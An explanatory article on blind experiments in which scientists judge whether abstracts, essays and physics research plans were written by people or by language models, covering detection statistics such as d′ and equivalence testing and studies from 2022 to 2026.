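# Experiments in which scientists judge AI-written research against human work

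## What a blind test of authorship measures

In a blind test of AI-written research, scientists read scientific texts, some written by people and some by AI systems, without being told which is which. They judge who wrote each text, how good it is, or both. The texts range from abstracts, the one-paragraph summaries at the head of research papers, to whole papers. The AI systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from very large collections of text to produce more of it. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices and found accuracy ranging from 28% to 100%, with most results close to guessing.

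In the simplest case, a scientist reads two abstracts and cannot say which one a machine wrote. This shows at least that the machine's abstract has surface fluency, meaning the qualities a reader can see without checking any claim, such as grammar, structure, tone and correct use of technical terms. A more interesting claim would be that the machine has research ability, the capacity to choose a worthwhile question, find a sound way to answer it, carry it out and draw conclusions that hold. That claim needs further evidence, because an abstract can read well even when it describes a clinical trial that nobody ran.

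### Three judging tasks

A judge can say whether a person or an AI wrote a text (an authorship judgment), rate the quality of the text or the research, or pick the better of two texts. Reports often treat these judgments as interchangeable, but their results can easily differ.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, recruited 19 people who all worked with language models and gave them roughly 9,000 examples in nine languages. The participants judged authorship correctly 87.6% of the time on average, but being able to detect machine text did not mean they liked it less. Their preferences split about evenly between human and machine texts, and leaned towards the machine texts when they could not identify the source.

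The two judgments also affect each other. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems and then guessed who had written each one. The AI poems got higher ratings, yet each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance that the reader called the poem human. Perhaps readers took their pleasure as evidence of a human author, but Chen and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as readers wanting to give consistent answers. Either way, when one judge answers both questions about an abstract, the answers are not independent evidence.

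Blinding matters for quality ratings because authorship labels change them. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by the model GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or false labels. Judges praised or faulted the same features depending on which author the label named. Without a label, judges can still guess who wrote a passage.

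Choosing the better of two texts is also different from scoring each one alone. In one example in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who compared two answers side by side preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored each answer alone marked the denser one down for being dense. Preferences also depend on the criterion. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), general readers had no clear preference between AI and expert writers on fidelity to an author's style (an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 is an even split), but they preferred the AI text on writing quality (1.82).

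### Turing's imitation game

All these tests descend from a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He was therefore comparing two error rates. Turing also predicted that computers around the year 2000 would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes. People often quote that figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a separate prediction.

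Experiments on scientific texts usually differ from Turing's game in that the judge cannot ask questions. Turing's interrogator could ask for a sonnet or a sum, but a scientist reading an abstract cannot ask why the trial stopped early or what happened to the patients who dropped out. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, call tests on finished text "static", and they measured something close to the effect of removing the questions. Interrogators in an earlier experiment had been right 64.8% of the time, while 109 students who only read a sample of the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. The interrogators were recruited through social media and the students from a university subject pool, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

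The time allowed for questioning probably matters as well. When Temtsin (2025) ran the game with GPT-4 and no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the model for a human. But questioning doesn't always reveal the model. *Who are you?* also cites a result by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged a newer model, GPT-4.5, to be human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona.

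The other departure from Turing's test is that the judge is an expert rather than an "average interrogator". Expertise in surgery helps a reader notice an implausible operation, but it does not teach them how language models write, which the annotators in Wang and colleagues' study knew. Sociologists have used imitation games for two decades to see whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, in one case physicists. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) conclude from this work that passing depends on the imitator's fluency and on the criteria the judges can apply. In their own Finnish-language test, judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and they were wrong more often than right in the rounds where they relied on linguistic cues.

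### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

In a hypothetical test, six surgeons each read ten AI-written and ten human-written abstracts and mark each one "AI" or "human". They answer "AI" in 30 of their 60 judgments of AI-written abstracts and in 6 of their 60 judgments of human-written ones.

The hit rate is the share of AI-written texts that judges correctly call AI-written, here 30 out of 60, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly call AI-written, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of human-written texts that judges get right, here (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70%. Plain accuracy gives the same result when there are equal numbers of AI-written and human-written texts. When the numbers are unequal, plain accuracy can make judges look better than they are. If 80% of the texts are AI-written, a judge who always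 answers "AI" has a plain accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The sensitivity index, d′ (say "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people pick out a signal from how readily they report one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(50%) = 0 and z(10%) = −1.28, the surgeons have a d′ of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. A d′ of zero would mean that they cannot tell AI-written work from human work at all.

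The surgeons correctly identified half of the machine abstracts and mistook one in ten human abstracts for machine-made ones. They did better than chance, because random guessing that caught half of the machine abstracts would also have mislabeled half of the human ones. The table compares this panel with three invented alternatives.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
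| 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | −0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |

The bottom row describes judges who call nearly everything "AI". They catch 90% of the machine texts but cannot distinguish them from human ones. Software detectors can also label too many texts as AI. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a test by Liang and colleagues of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. All the essays were human-written, and the average false-alarm rate was 61.3%.

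The criterion is how readily a judge answers "AI", and it can change without any change in d′. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes training in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so better scores afterwards might have come from a greater readiness to answer "AI". But d′ also rose, by 0.36, which a change in criterion alone would not produce.

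A bias towards answering "human" cannot by itself produce a d′ below zero, which is worse than chance, because it shifts the criterion for all texts alike, as Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*. For that, judges must link cues to the wrong kind of author, for instance by taking polish as a sign of human writing. In a small panel, a negative value may also be sampling error. Small panels have another problem, which is that a judge who catches all ten AI texts has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI texts, giving a hit rate of 10.5 out of 11.

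Even a reliably measured d′ of zero could mean either that the texts do not differ or that they differ and the judges miss it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these possibilities by showing more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story and asking them to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's. For answers by GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 when people looked for the AI and 1.10 when they looked for the human. For answers by the later GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still sorted the pairs with 98% balanced accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so most of the difference remained but people were worse at detecting it. However, a judge who identifies the AI's answer by its lack of typos learns nothing about the quality of its reasoning.

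### "No difference found" and "shown equal"

The surgeons also rate the quality of each abstract from 1 to 7. The AI texts average 0.2 points lower, and the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the abstracts were equally good. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call that inference one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. They explain that the same result can arise because no meaningful difference exists, or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one.

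To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a standard primer. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, say half a point. They then test two hypotheses: that the AI texts are worse by at least half a point, and that they are better by at least half a point. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is too small to matter. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −0.5 and +0.5. If the surgeons' interval runs from −0.6 to +0.2, the result is inconclusive. With many more judges, it might run from −0.35 to −0.05, which would mean the AI texts were detectably worse, but by too little to matter in practice.

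In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if identification did not differ significantly from chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. On their scale from −1 (every verdict wrong) to +1 (every verdict right), the mean was 0.03, and the reported spread implies a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. The model passed because the test found no significant difference from chance, but the upper end of the interval corresponds to judges who are right about two times in three.

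Thirty-six judges is a lot for an expert panel. Seven of the 30 studies in Ramos's review had eight or fewer. Ramos computed each margin of error from the number of judges, which is strict but sensible, because one person's twenty verdicts all reflect that person's habits. If a panel of eight scores 50%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. For a panel of four, the range is 15% to 85%. The review's 100% result came from two expert judges of poetry, and the lower end of its margin of error is 34%. Counting all 60 of the surgeons' verdicts on AI texts as independent would narrow the range around their 50% hit rate to 38–62%, but those verdicts did not come from 60 different surgeons.

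Adding more texts does not make up for having too few judges. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored 290 items from each of eight systems, and the differences between systems looked highly significant (p below 10⁻¹⁶). When the analysis treated the three raters as a sample from a wider population, p rose to 0.76. Using experts does not solve the problem either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two screened experts who compared the same pair of AI answers disagreed 50.1% of the time.

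### Three questions for every experiment

Good statistics alone don't show what the judges were judging. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rank the claims an evaluation can support, from surface plausibility up to scientific contribution. Where a blind test falls on that scale depends mostly on the answers to three questions.

In a blind test, the machine may have written one paragraph, proposed the idea, or run the experiments. If a person reads eight drafts and sends the judges the best, some of the quality the judges see comes from that person's selection. In a benchmark of machine-learning competitions that Zhang and colleagues describe, for example, the model o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts, but at least one of eight attempts did so in 34.1% of cases.

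How much of the research a model does depends on what the researchers give it. A model that receives a finished paper's title and results only has to write them up. Such help can have a large effect. On a set of scientific programming problems, the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 4.6% of the main problems without background knowledge from scientists and 12.3% with it. In both conditions, experts had already broken each problem into steps, which is a good part of the research.

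A judge who sees only an abstract can look for contradictions and compare the claims with what she already knows. With the data and code, she could also test whether the results hold. Zhang and colleagues cite literature surveys by an AI system called DeepResearch that scored 4.42 out of 5 for content. When a language model tried to answer specific questions about the topic using only passages from those surveys, the score was 1.97 out of 10.

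## Medical abstracts, from ChatGPT in 2022 to three models in 2026

Two experiments on medical abstracts, almost four years apart, gave blinded readers nearly the same task of marking each abstract as the work of a person or an AI system. In the first, ChatGPT got only a title and made up the rest, and readers told the texts apart fairly well. In the second, three newer models summarised the text of finished studies, and readers could barely tell the texts apart. The experiments in between do not follow a simple trend.

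### Fifty titles for ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gao and colleagues posted their experiment as a preprint in December and published it in a journal in 2023. Later studies still compare their results with it, including the second of the two experiments, *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026).

Gao and colleagues collected 50 abstracts from recent issues of *Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. For each one, they gave ChatGPT the title and the name of the journal and asked for an abstract in that journal's style. The prompt also contained a link to the article, but ChatGPT could not open links. The papers came out in late 2022, after its training data ended in September 2021, so it had to make up all the patient numbers, effects and conclusions. The team used the first answer each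 time, without editing it.

The invented details were plausible. Patient group sizes in the generated abstracts correlated with those in the real ones (0.76 on a logarithmic scale), apparently because ChatGPT had learned from its training data that a study of hypertension enrols far more people than a study of monkeypox. It did worse on format, and only 8 of the 50 generated abstracts used the target journal's headings.

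Four members of the research team acted as judges. All of them were used to reading abstracts, and all of them knew that the set was mixed. The team worked with pairs of reviewers: for each title a coin flip decided which reviewer got the real abstract and which got ChatGPT's version, so nobody saw both. Each reviewer judged 25 texts. Between them they called 34 of the 50 generated abstracts generated, a hit rate of 68%, and 7 of the 50 real ones, a false-alarm rate of 14%. The sensitivity index, which is zero for judges who cannot discriminate at all, comes out as

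d′ = z(0.68) − z(0.14) = 0.47 − (−1.08) ≈ 1.5

The reviewers' balanced accuracy was 77%, well above guessing. They let through 32% of the generated abstracts and rejected only 14% of the real ones, which suggests they were more trusting than sceptical. Gao and colleagues, however, took these rejections as a sign that their reviewers were very sceptical.

The reviewers described the abstracts they suspected as superficial, vague and formulaic. Vagueness is a sensible cue when the writer had no data. Some reviewers also looked for alternative spellings and checked whether the abstract gave a clinical trial registration number, which a reader can look up in a public register to see whether the trial exists.

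The GPT-2 Output Detector, a program that estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text, did better than the reviewers. It caught 86% of the generated abstracts with a false-alarm rate of 6%, a d′ of about 2.6. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the cut-off that worked best on these same abstracts. The program gave about the same scores to the generated abstracts that reviewers caught and to those they missed, so it probably responded to different features of the text than the reviewers did.

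Results from four judges are weak evidence about scientists in general, especially when the judges come from the team that designed the test. Each abstract also had only one judge, so the experiment cannot show whether judges would have agreed on which abstracts looked suspicious.

### Fifteen urology studies with four abstracts each

In an experiment published in October 2026, Hack and colleagues took 15 recent urology articles, including clinical trials, systematic reviews and guideline summaries, and removed all identifying details. They gave the text of each article, without its abstract, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. They asked each model for a new abstract of 230 to 250 words under four standard headings and told it not to use any number that was not in the text.

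The team used ordinary paid subscriptions, as a busy doctor might. They switched off web search so that no model could find the published abstract, generated each abstract once and did not edit the result. The models still had to select which findings to report, how many figures to keep and what to emphasise. For the human versions, the team used the published abstracts, changing only the heading labels to match.

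Eight urologists each read all 60 abstracts. Seven were residents, who were still training in the specialty, and one was an attending, a fully qualified senior doctor. They labelled each abstract "human", "AI" or "unsure", then rated their confidence and the abstract's quality and credibility on scales from 1 to 5. The main analysis excluded the 14 "unsure" answers from the 480 judgments.

The urologists were right about 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. The hit rate is therefore 49.3% and the false-alarm rate 37.6%:

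d′ = z(0.493) − z(0.376) = −0.02 − (−0.32) ≈ 0.3

The average hides large differences between the models.

| Source of the abstract | Judged "AI" | d′ against the human abstracts | Quality rating | Credibility rating | Numerical values per abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (human) | 37.6% | – | 3.52 | 3.39 | 29.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 34.5 |
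| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 | 3.21 | 3.28 | 65.8 |

In the Claude comparison, the urologists labeled 46 of 115 machine abstracts (40%) and 44 of 117 human abstracts (38%) as AI-written, so they suspected Claude's abstracts only slightly more often.

Hack and colleagues mainly compare how often reviewers were right about human abstracts with how often they were right about each model's, which does not measure how well reviewers could tell the two apart. Reviewers' accuracy on Claude's abstracts differs significantly from their accuracy on human ones (40.0% against 62.4%, p = .003), while their accuracy on GPT-5.5's does not (56.8%, p = .692). But a panel that ignored the texts and answered "human" 60% of the time would be right about 60% of the human abstracts and 40% of the AI ones, which is almost exactly the result for Claude. The urologists were best at distinguishing GPT-5.5's abstracts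 from human ones, despite the non-significant result. The comparison between the two models does not have this problem, and it also favours Claude, because reviewers recognised its abstracts less often than GPT-5.5's (p = .038).

Three quarters of the abstracts were AI-written, but overall the urologists answered "AI" in 46% of their judgments, roughly as if they expected an even mix.

Reviewers' confidence did not predict their accuracy (p = .749). They were right in 49.8% of the 203 judgments where they rated their confidence 4 out of 5, and in 61.0% of those where they rated it 5. At the lowest rating they were right 66.7% of the time, but they made only nine such judgments.

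The urologists did not agree with each other either. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among several judges beyond chance, was −0.009, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A sensitivity as weak as 0.3 would raise κ only to about 0.01, so the two results are compatible. The κ value does rule out the possibility that nearly everyone thought the same handful of abstracts were machine-written while the rest passed unnoticed.

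Only GPT-5.5's abstracts were rated significantly lower in quality than the published ones (p = .046). They contained about twice as many numerical values as those from any other source, and Hack and colleagues suggest that this density may have seemed mechanical, which would explain both the low ratings and the easier detection. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between sources (p = .577), but this is weak evidence that the abstracts were equally credible, because the reviewers hardly agreed on credibility. The reliability of their average rating was 0.057, where 1 is perfect, and a measure that noisy would miss most real differences.

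One urologist gave 9 of the 14 "unsure" answers. When the team left this reviewer out, the comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Gemini with human abstracts both changed from non-significant to significant. The team treats the results for those two models as exploratory. The Claude result held in every version of the analysis.

### Who had done the research

ChatGPT's 2022 abstracts described trials that never took place, so a reader who mistook one for a real abstract came away with false findings. Claude's 2026 abstracts summarised real studies, and a urologist who mistook one for human work was wrong only about who had written it.

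In the urology experiment, people chose the question, recruited the patients, collected the data and worked out the results before the models wrote the abstracts. In the earlier experiment, ChatGPT's abstracts described research that nobody had done. Neither experiment asked a model to find a question, design a study or analyse data, so neither could measure research ability. The judges also had little to check, because they saw only the abstracts.

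For the same reason, the fall in d′ from 1.5 to 0.3 does not measure how much the models improved. They did get better at writing, but the task also became easier to do convincingly, because a model given the results can be specific. The urologists still seem to have looked for vagueness. Their comments named generic writing and a lack of concrete clinical detail as the main signs of AI, even though the AI abstracts contained more numerical values on average than the human ones.

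### Why accuracy runs from about 32% to 93%

Researchers can sometimes recognize a model's abstract even when the model has been given the rest of the paper. In another experiment, a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, received 30 basic-science papers from *Nature*, *Genome Biology* and *Biological Psychiatry* without their abstracts and wrote new ones. Eight experienced researchers identified the source correctly in 224 of 240 judgments, or 93%. They rated the tool's abstracts at 4.72 out of 10, against 8.09 for the originals.

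These judges had two advantages over the urologists. They read the full papers before rating the abstracts, so they could see what an abstract had left out or got wrong. In 3 of the 30 cases the machine's conclusion was wrong, which someone who didn't know the paper might miss. They also seem to have made one choice per paper between the two versions, since eight judges and 30 papers give exactly 240 judgments. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone. If they did choose this way, 93% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, using the formula for paired choices, d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

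There is some direct evidence that pairing helps raters tell AI articles from human ones. Raters who judged radiology editorials, some of them written by GPT-4, correctly identified the source of about 58% of the articles they saw singly and about 70% when they saw a human and an AI article together.

#### Length and layout

The GPT-3.5 tool's abstracts were also recognizable by their shape, and a judge could do well in this test by picking the abstract with less content. The researchers identified 84% correctly when the abstract had four headings, 96% when it had three and 100% when it had none. The generated abstracts without headings averaged 143 words, although the prompt asked for 200, while the published ones averaged 208. In abstracts with three headings, the results took up 66 words in the generated versions and 136 in the published ones, but the generated conclusions were longer.

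In the urology experiment, unusual length was a sign of a human abstract. The published abstracts had between 135 and 572 words, and the models' had between 241 and 377. The three shortest abstracts and the longest one were all human, and so were the three with almost no numerical results. A reviewer who guessed that very short or long abstracts were human would have got a few more right without judging the writing at all. The urologists' d′ of 0.3 may therefore slightly overstate how well they could tell human writing from AI writing.

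#### Models

The gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 shows that the choice of model matters even when the prompt and the source papers stay the same. A closely related experiment in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) also found differences between models. According to Hack and colleagues' summary, 20 clinicians judged abstracts by people and by four models, with an overall accuracy of 44.7%. Claude was again among the models that readers most often took for human, and xAI's Grok was by far the easiest to detect.

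The urology paper presents this as confirmation from an independent study. But the two experiments share a first author and a nearly identical design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from another group using its own prompt. Their results also differ in that the otolaryngologists more often mistook human abstracts for AI, while the urologists leaned towards "human". The otolaryngologists' accuracy of 44.7% cannot show that they did worse than chance, because plain accuracy depends on the mix of texts and on which answer the judges favour.

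Model improvements over time explain less of the spread than one might expect, since early versions of ChatGPT produced both the highest and the lowest results among these tests. The highest, 93%, came from GPT-3.5. The lowest came from *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, which used a version of ChatGPT from May 2023. Its prompt contained only the topic of a study, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Three orthopaedic professors judged 21 abstracts and were right 31.7% of the time, and three residents were right 34.9% of the time. A seventh reviewer, a doctor from outside orthopaedics with long experience of research and reviewing, was right 76.2% of the time.

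The six surgeons would have been right about half the time if they had guessed at random. They scored around a third, so they must have relied on the same wrong cue, such as assuming that a professional had written any smooth text. With only 21 abstracts, a few misleading ones could have lowered all six scores, and the result would then depend partly on which abstracts the researchers chose.

#### Judges and genres

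Seniority did not help the orthopaedic professors, and it helped little in spine surgery. *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* used eight reviewers with more than ten years in the field. They labelled 62 of 128 AI abstracts and 49 of 112 human abstracts as AI-written, a d′ of about 0.1. The AI abstracts came from the first generation of chatbots, but among the 2026 results only the figure for Claude is closer to chance.

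In the systematic review by Ramos, accuracy averaged 58% for application statements and academic texts, with each study weighted by its number of judges. The lowest and highest figures in the review, 28% and 100%, came from translations into Arabic and from poetry, not from scientific writing. Of its 24 results on text of any kind, only two were clearly above 50% after allowing for the number of judges, and those concerned Hungarian stories and conversations with a chatbot.

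In one of the larger academic studies in the review, 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses. They correctly identified 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones. The study is one of the few with enough information to calculate a d′, which is listed in the table with the others.

| Texts | Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, written from titles (2022) | 4 | 68% | 14% | 1.5 |
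| Spine-surgery abstracts | 8 | 48% | 44% | 0.1 |
| Excerpts in the style of German theses | 63 | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Urology abstracts, written from full texts (2026) | 8 | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |

All of these values have wide margins, and differences of a few tenths between panels of eight mean very little. The first row stands out, and it is the only one of the four whose judges belonged to the research team.

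Accuracy can depend more on who the readers are than on the genre. Ramos lists two tests on personal statements for medical training. In one, 17 members of an admissions committee were 56% accurate at judging whether a person or an AI wrote each statement. In the other, two raters for a physical therapy programme identified the AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy and nearly always agreed with each other. The two tests used different statements, so differences between the readers may not fully explain the gap. Still, a panel's average can hide a few readers who detect AI text very well.

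According to the same review, 20 experienced surgeons were right only 54% of the time when judging full manuscripts in oral and maxillofacial surgery, each about 2,500 words long. Longer texts have more places for errors, but the extra length probably helps mainly when judges use it to check something. Hack, Attal and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Bot*, compared whole review articles in otolaryngology by people and by models. GPT's articles were fluent and stylistically strong but clearly weaker in depth of analysis and citation accuracy, and Gemini 2.0 invented a substantial share of its references. Readers of abstracts cannot catch invented references, because abstracts have no reference list.

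These comparisons suggest that much of the spread in results comes from whether judges had access to the source paper and from visible quirks in the machine's output. The model matters too, but a percentage from one specialty is a poor guide to how readers would judge another set of abstracts, even if the same model wrote them.

### From guessing authors to choosing winners

Journals and congresses ask their reviewers which submissions are good enough, and rarely ask them to guess who wrote a text. At a large national cardiology congress, Kresoja (2025), in *Evaluation of the performance of fully artificial intelligence generated vs human-authored abstracts*, put AI-generated abstracts through the blinded rating that real submissions receive. Hack and colleagues report that the ratings did not differ significantly from those for human abstracts. This test is closer to a real decision than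 guessing authorship, since such ratings help decide which work a congress presents. However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups were equal.

In 2024, the journal *Stroke* ran an essay contest between humans and AI. Silva, Khera and colleagues report the results in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*. Human authors submitted 22 essays on disputed questions in stroke care, and four language models produced another 12. Thirty-eight blinded members of the editorial board rated the essays, chose the best on each topic and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. Human and AI essays received mostly similar ratings, but the AI essays scored higher on composition.

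The board members identified the type of author correctly 50% of the time. Always answering "human" would have been right for 65% of the whole set, because humans wrote more of the essays. Members with more experience of language models did better.

Board members were biased against choosing an essay as the best on its topic if they thought an AI had written it. They were also more likely to suspect that an AI had written the persuasive essays (odds ratio 1.53, 95% interval 1.09 to 2.16). Chen and colleagues found the reverse for poems, where readers tended to attribute the ones they liked to a human.

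Some of that penalty must have fallen on human authors. AI essays made up 35% of the contest. If all essays had about the same number of readers, the board would have been wrong only 35% of the time by mistaking every AI essay for a human one. It was wrong 50% of the time, so in at least 15% of all its judgments it mistook a human essay for an AI one. That is nearly one in four of its judgments on human essays.

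*LLM or Human?* (2026) compared human abstracts, fully generated ones and human abstracts that a language model had revised. Readers were confident that they could tell the three kinds apart, but they could not do so reliably. They rated the revised abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest. Their guesses about authorship also affected the ratings, in favour of abstracts they believed to be human.

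That ranking suggests that a person and a model together may write a better abstract than the model alone. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse arrangement, in which people revised the model's text. They used 45 published conference papers from computer science instead of medicine. They had GPT-4o extract the relevant passages from each paper, checked the extracts by hand and then had GPT-4o write an abstract from them.

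The researchers assigned 297 people with a computing background to edit either the AI abstracts or the published human ones. They told half of these editors where their abstracts came from. Each person edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if a randomly chosen one was accepted. Afterwards 159 reviewers, most of them graduate students, compared the edited versions with the published originals without knowing the source. Three reviewers scored each version, and the majority decided.

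| | Editors did not know the source | Editors knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that began as human work | 73.0% accepted | 73.6% accepted |
| Abstracts that began as AI work | 70.6% accepted | 77.3% accepted |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment is large enough to put some limit on their size. For editors who did not know the source, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the human abstracts to about 5 in favour of the AI ones. That would rule out a gap of ten points but leave a gap of five quite possible. This rough calculation treats the 450 abstracts as independent, and the true interval is probably wider because they all come from the same 45 papers.

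Editors who did not know the source also changed less in the AI abstracts, an average of 245 characters compared with 310 in the human ones, and found them more readable. Editors with doctorates were the exception and made more changes to the AI abstracts. Hazra and colleagues think experience of academic writing may help people notice peculiarities of AI text that others take for good prose.

The acceptance rates themselves are harder to interpret. Reviewers used a scale from 0 to 100 on which 50 meant that the edited abstract was as good as the published one, and only a score above 50 counted as a vote to accept. Taken literally, the scores mean that in about 73% of cases most reviewers preferred the edited version even when it was the published abstract with some changes by a stranger. It seems more likely that many reviewers were judging whether the edited abstract did "adequate justice"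 to the research, which was the question printed above the scale. Reviewers could also earn an $8 bonus for a score close to the median of the three reviewers, which may have discouraged unusual verdicts.

Unlike the urologists, these reviewers saw the published abstract alongside the edited one, so they could check whether the edited version kept the main findings. Hazra and colleagues chose papers that had already passed peer review so that research quality would not affect the verdicts.

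## One-page research plans in physics and astronomy

Writing a research plan requires deciding what to do, in what order and with which tools, so judging plans is closer to judging research ability than judging abstracts, which present the research as finished. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI plans for eight projects, on subjects from merging black holes to the laser machining of ceramics. The four physicists who judged the plans usually recognised the AI ones, but on average rated them the same as the human ones.

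### Eight projects, 32 plans

Each project came from a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic in their normal research. This expert wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal paragraph, all without AI, and then a one-page plan. Between June and September 2025, a student from outside the project's specialty gave the same title and paragraphs to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, mainly GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The student ran a fixed prompt once on each model and kept the output. This produced 8 human plans and 24 AI plans.

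The experts and the models followed the same template and knew the rating criteria. Each plan had a title, one sentence of background, one sentence on the goal and a method of at most five steps in under 300 words, with an approximate time for each step. The template removed differences in length and layout, which had helped reveal which abstracts came from GPT-3.5 in an earlier experiment. It also left specialists very little room to show deeper knowledge and required a short, tidy list, which language models produce easily.

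The team then ran only the human plans through ChatGPT, telling it to correct typos and grammar and change the content as little as possible. Typos are an easy sign of a human author, so removing them made the test harder. But the reviewers never saw an unedited human plan, and the editing may have raised the human plans' marks for clarity. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the text changed.

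Researchers disagree about what to call human text that a language model has edited. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a dataset where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. By that definition, none of the 32 plans was fully human. A reviewer who labelled an edited human plan "AI" was wrong about who had planned the research but might have correctly noticed the model's wording.

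Even after the editing, a reader could have picked out the human plan for one project from its timetable, without judging the physics. Liu and colleagues print all four plans for this project, which asks whether a certain kind of field could have driven inflation, the rapid expansion of the very early universe. The human plan describes the work as an internship and allows 12 to 16 weeks, while the plans by ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek allow 20, 15 and 12 months. The expert evidently knew how much time was available, but the background and goal given to the models did not mention it.

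### Recognised but rated equal

The four reviewers, all authors of the paper, were faculty members or senior postdocs. Each read all 32 plans, judged who had written each one and then rated its clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, each from 1 to 5.

The physicists correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4, compared with 0.3 for the urologists. They recognized ChatGPT's plans most often (84%), followed by DeepSeek's (81%) and Claude's (72%).

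Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%. The reviewers weren't told what share of the plans was AI-written, and anyone who expected an even mix would have called too many AI plans human, so the weakest reviewer may still have seen some difference. With only four reviewers and such a wide spread, another panel could easily have averaged ten points higher or lower.

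The same reviewers gave the human plans an average quality rating of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. ChatGPT's plans averaged 3.25, Claude's 3.52 and DeepSeek's 3.74. Reviewers can therefore recognise AI work without thinking less of it, as the experiments on general text also suggested. For example, a reviewer may notice that a plan's timings are suspiciously round and still find its method sensible.

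The scores were nearly tied, but the true difference could be several tenths of a point. The human plans' scores had a standard deviation of 0.59 across the eight projects, so their average has a 90% margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, before accounting for the choice of reviewers.

Ratings also varied between projects in ways the average does not show. The reviewers rated the human plan higher in five of the eight projects and favoured the AI plans in the other three. They favoured the AI plans most clearly in a project on the surroundings of merging black holes, where the human plan scored only 2.4, compared with an average of about 3.7 for the other seven human plans.

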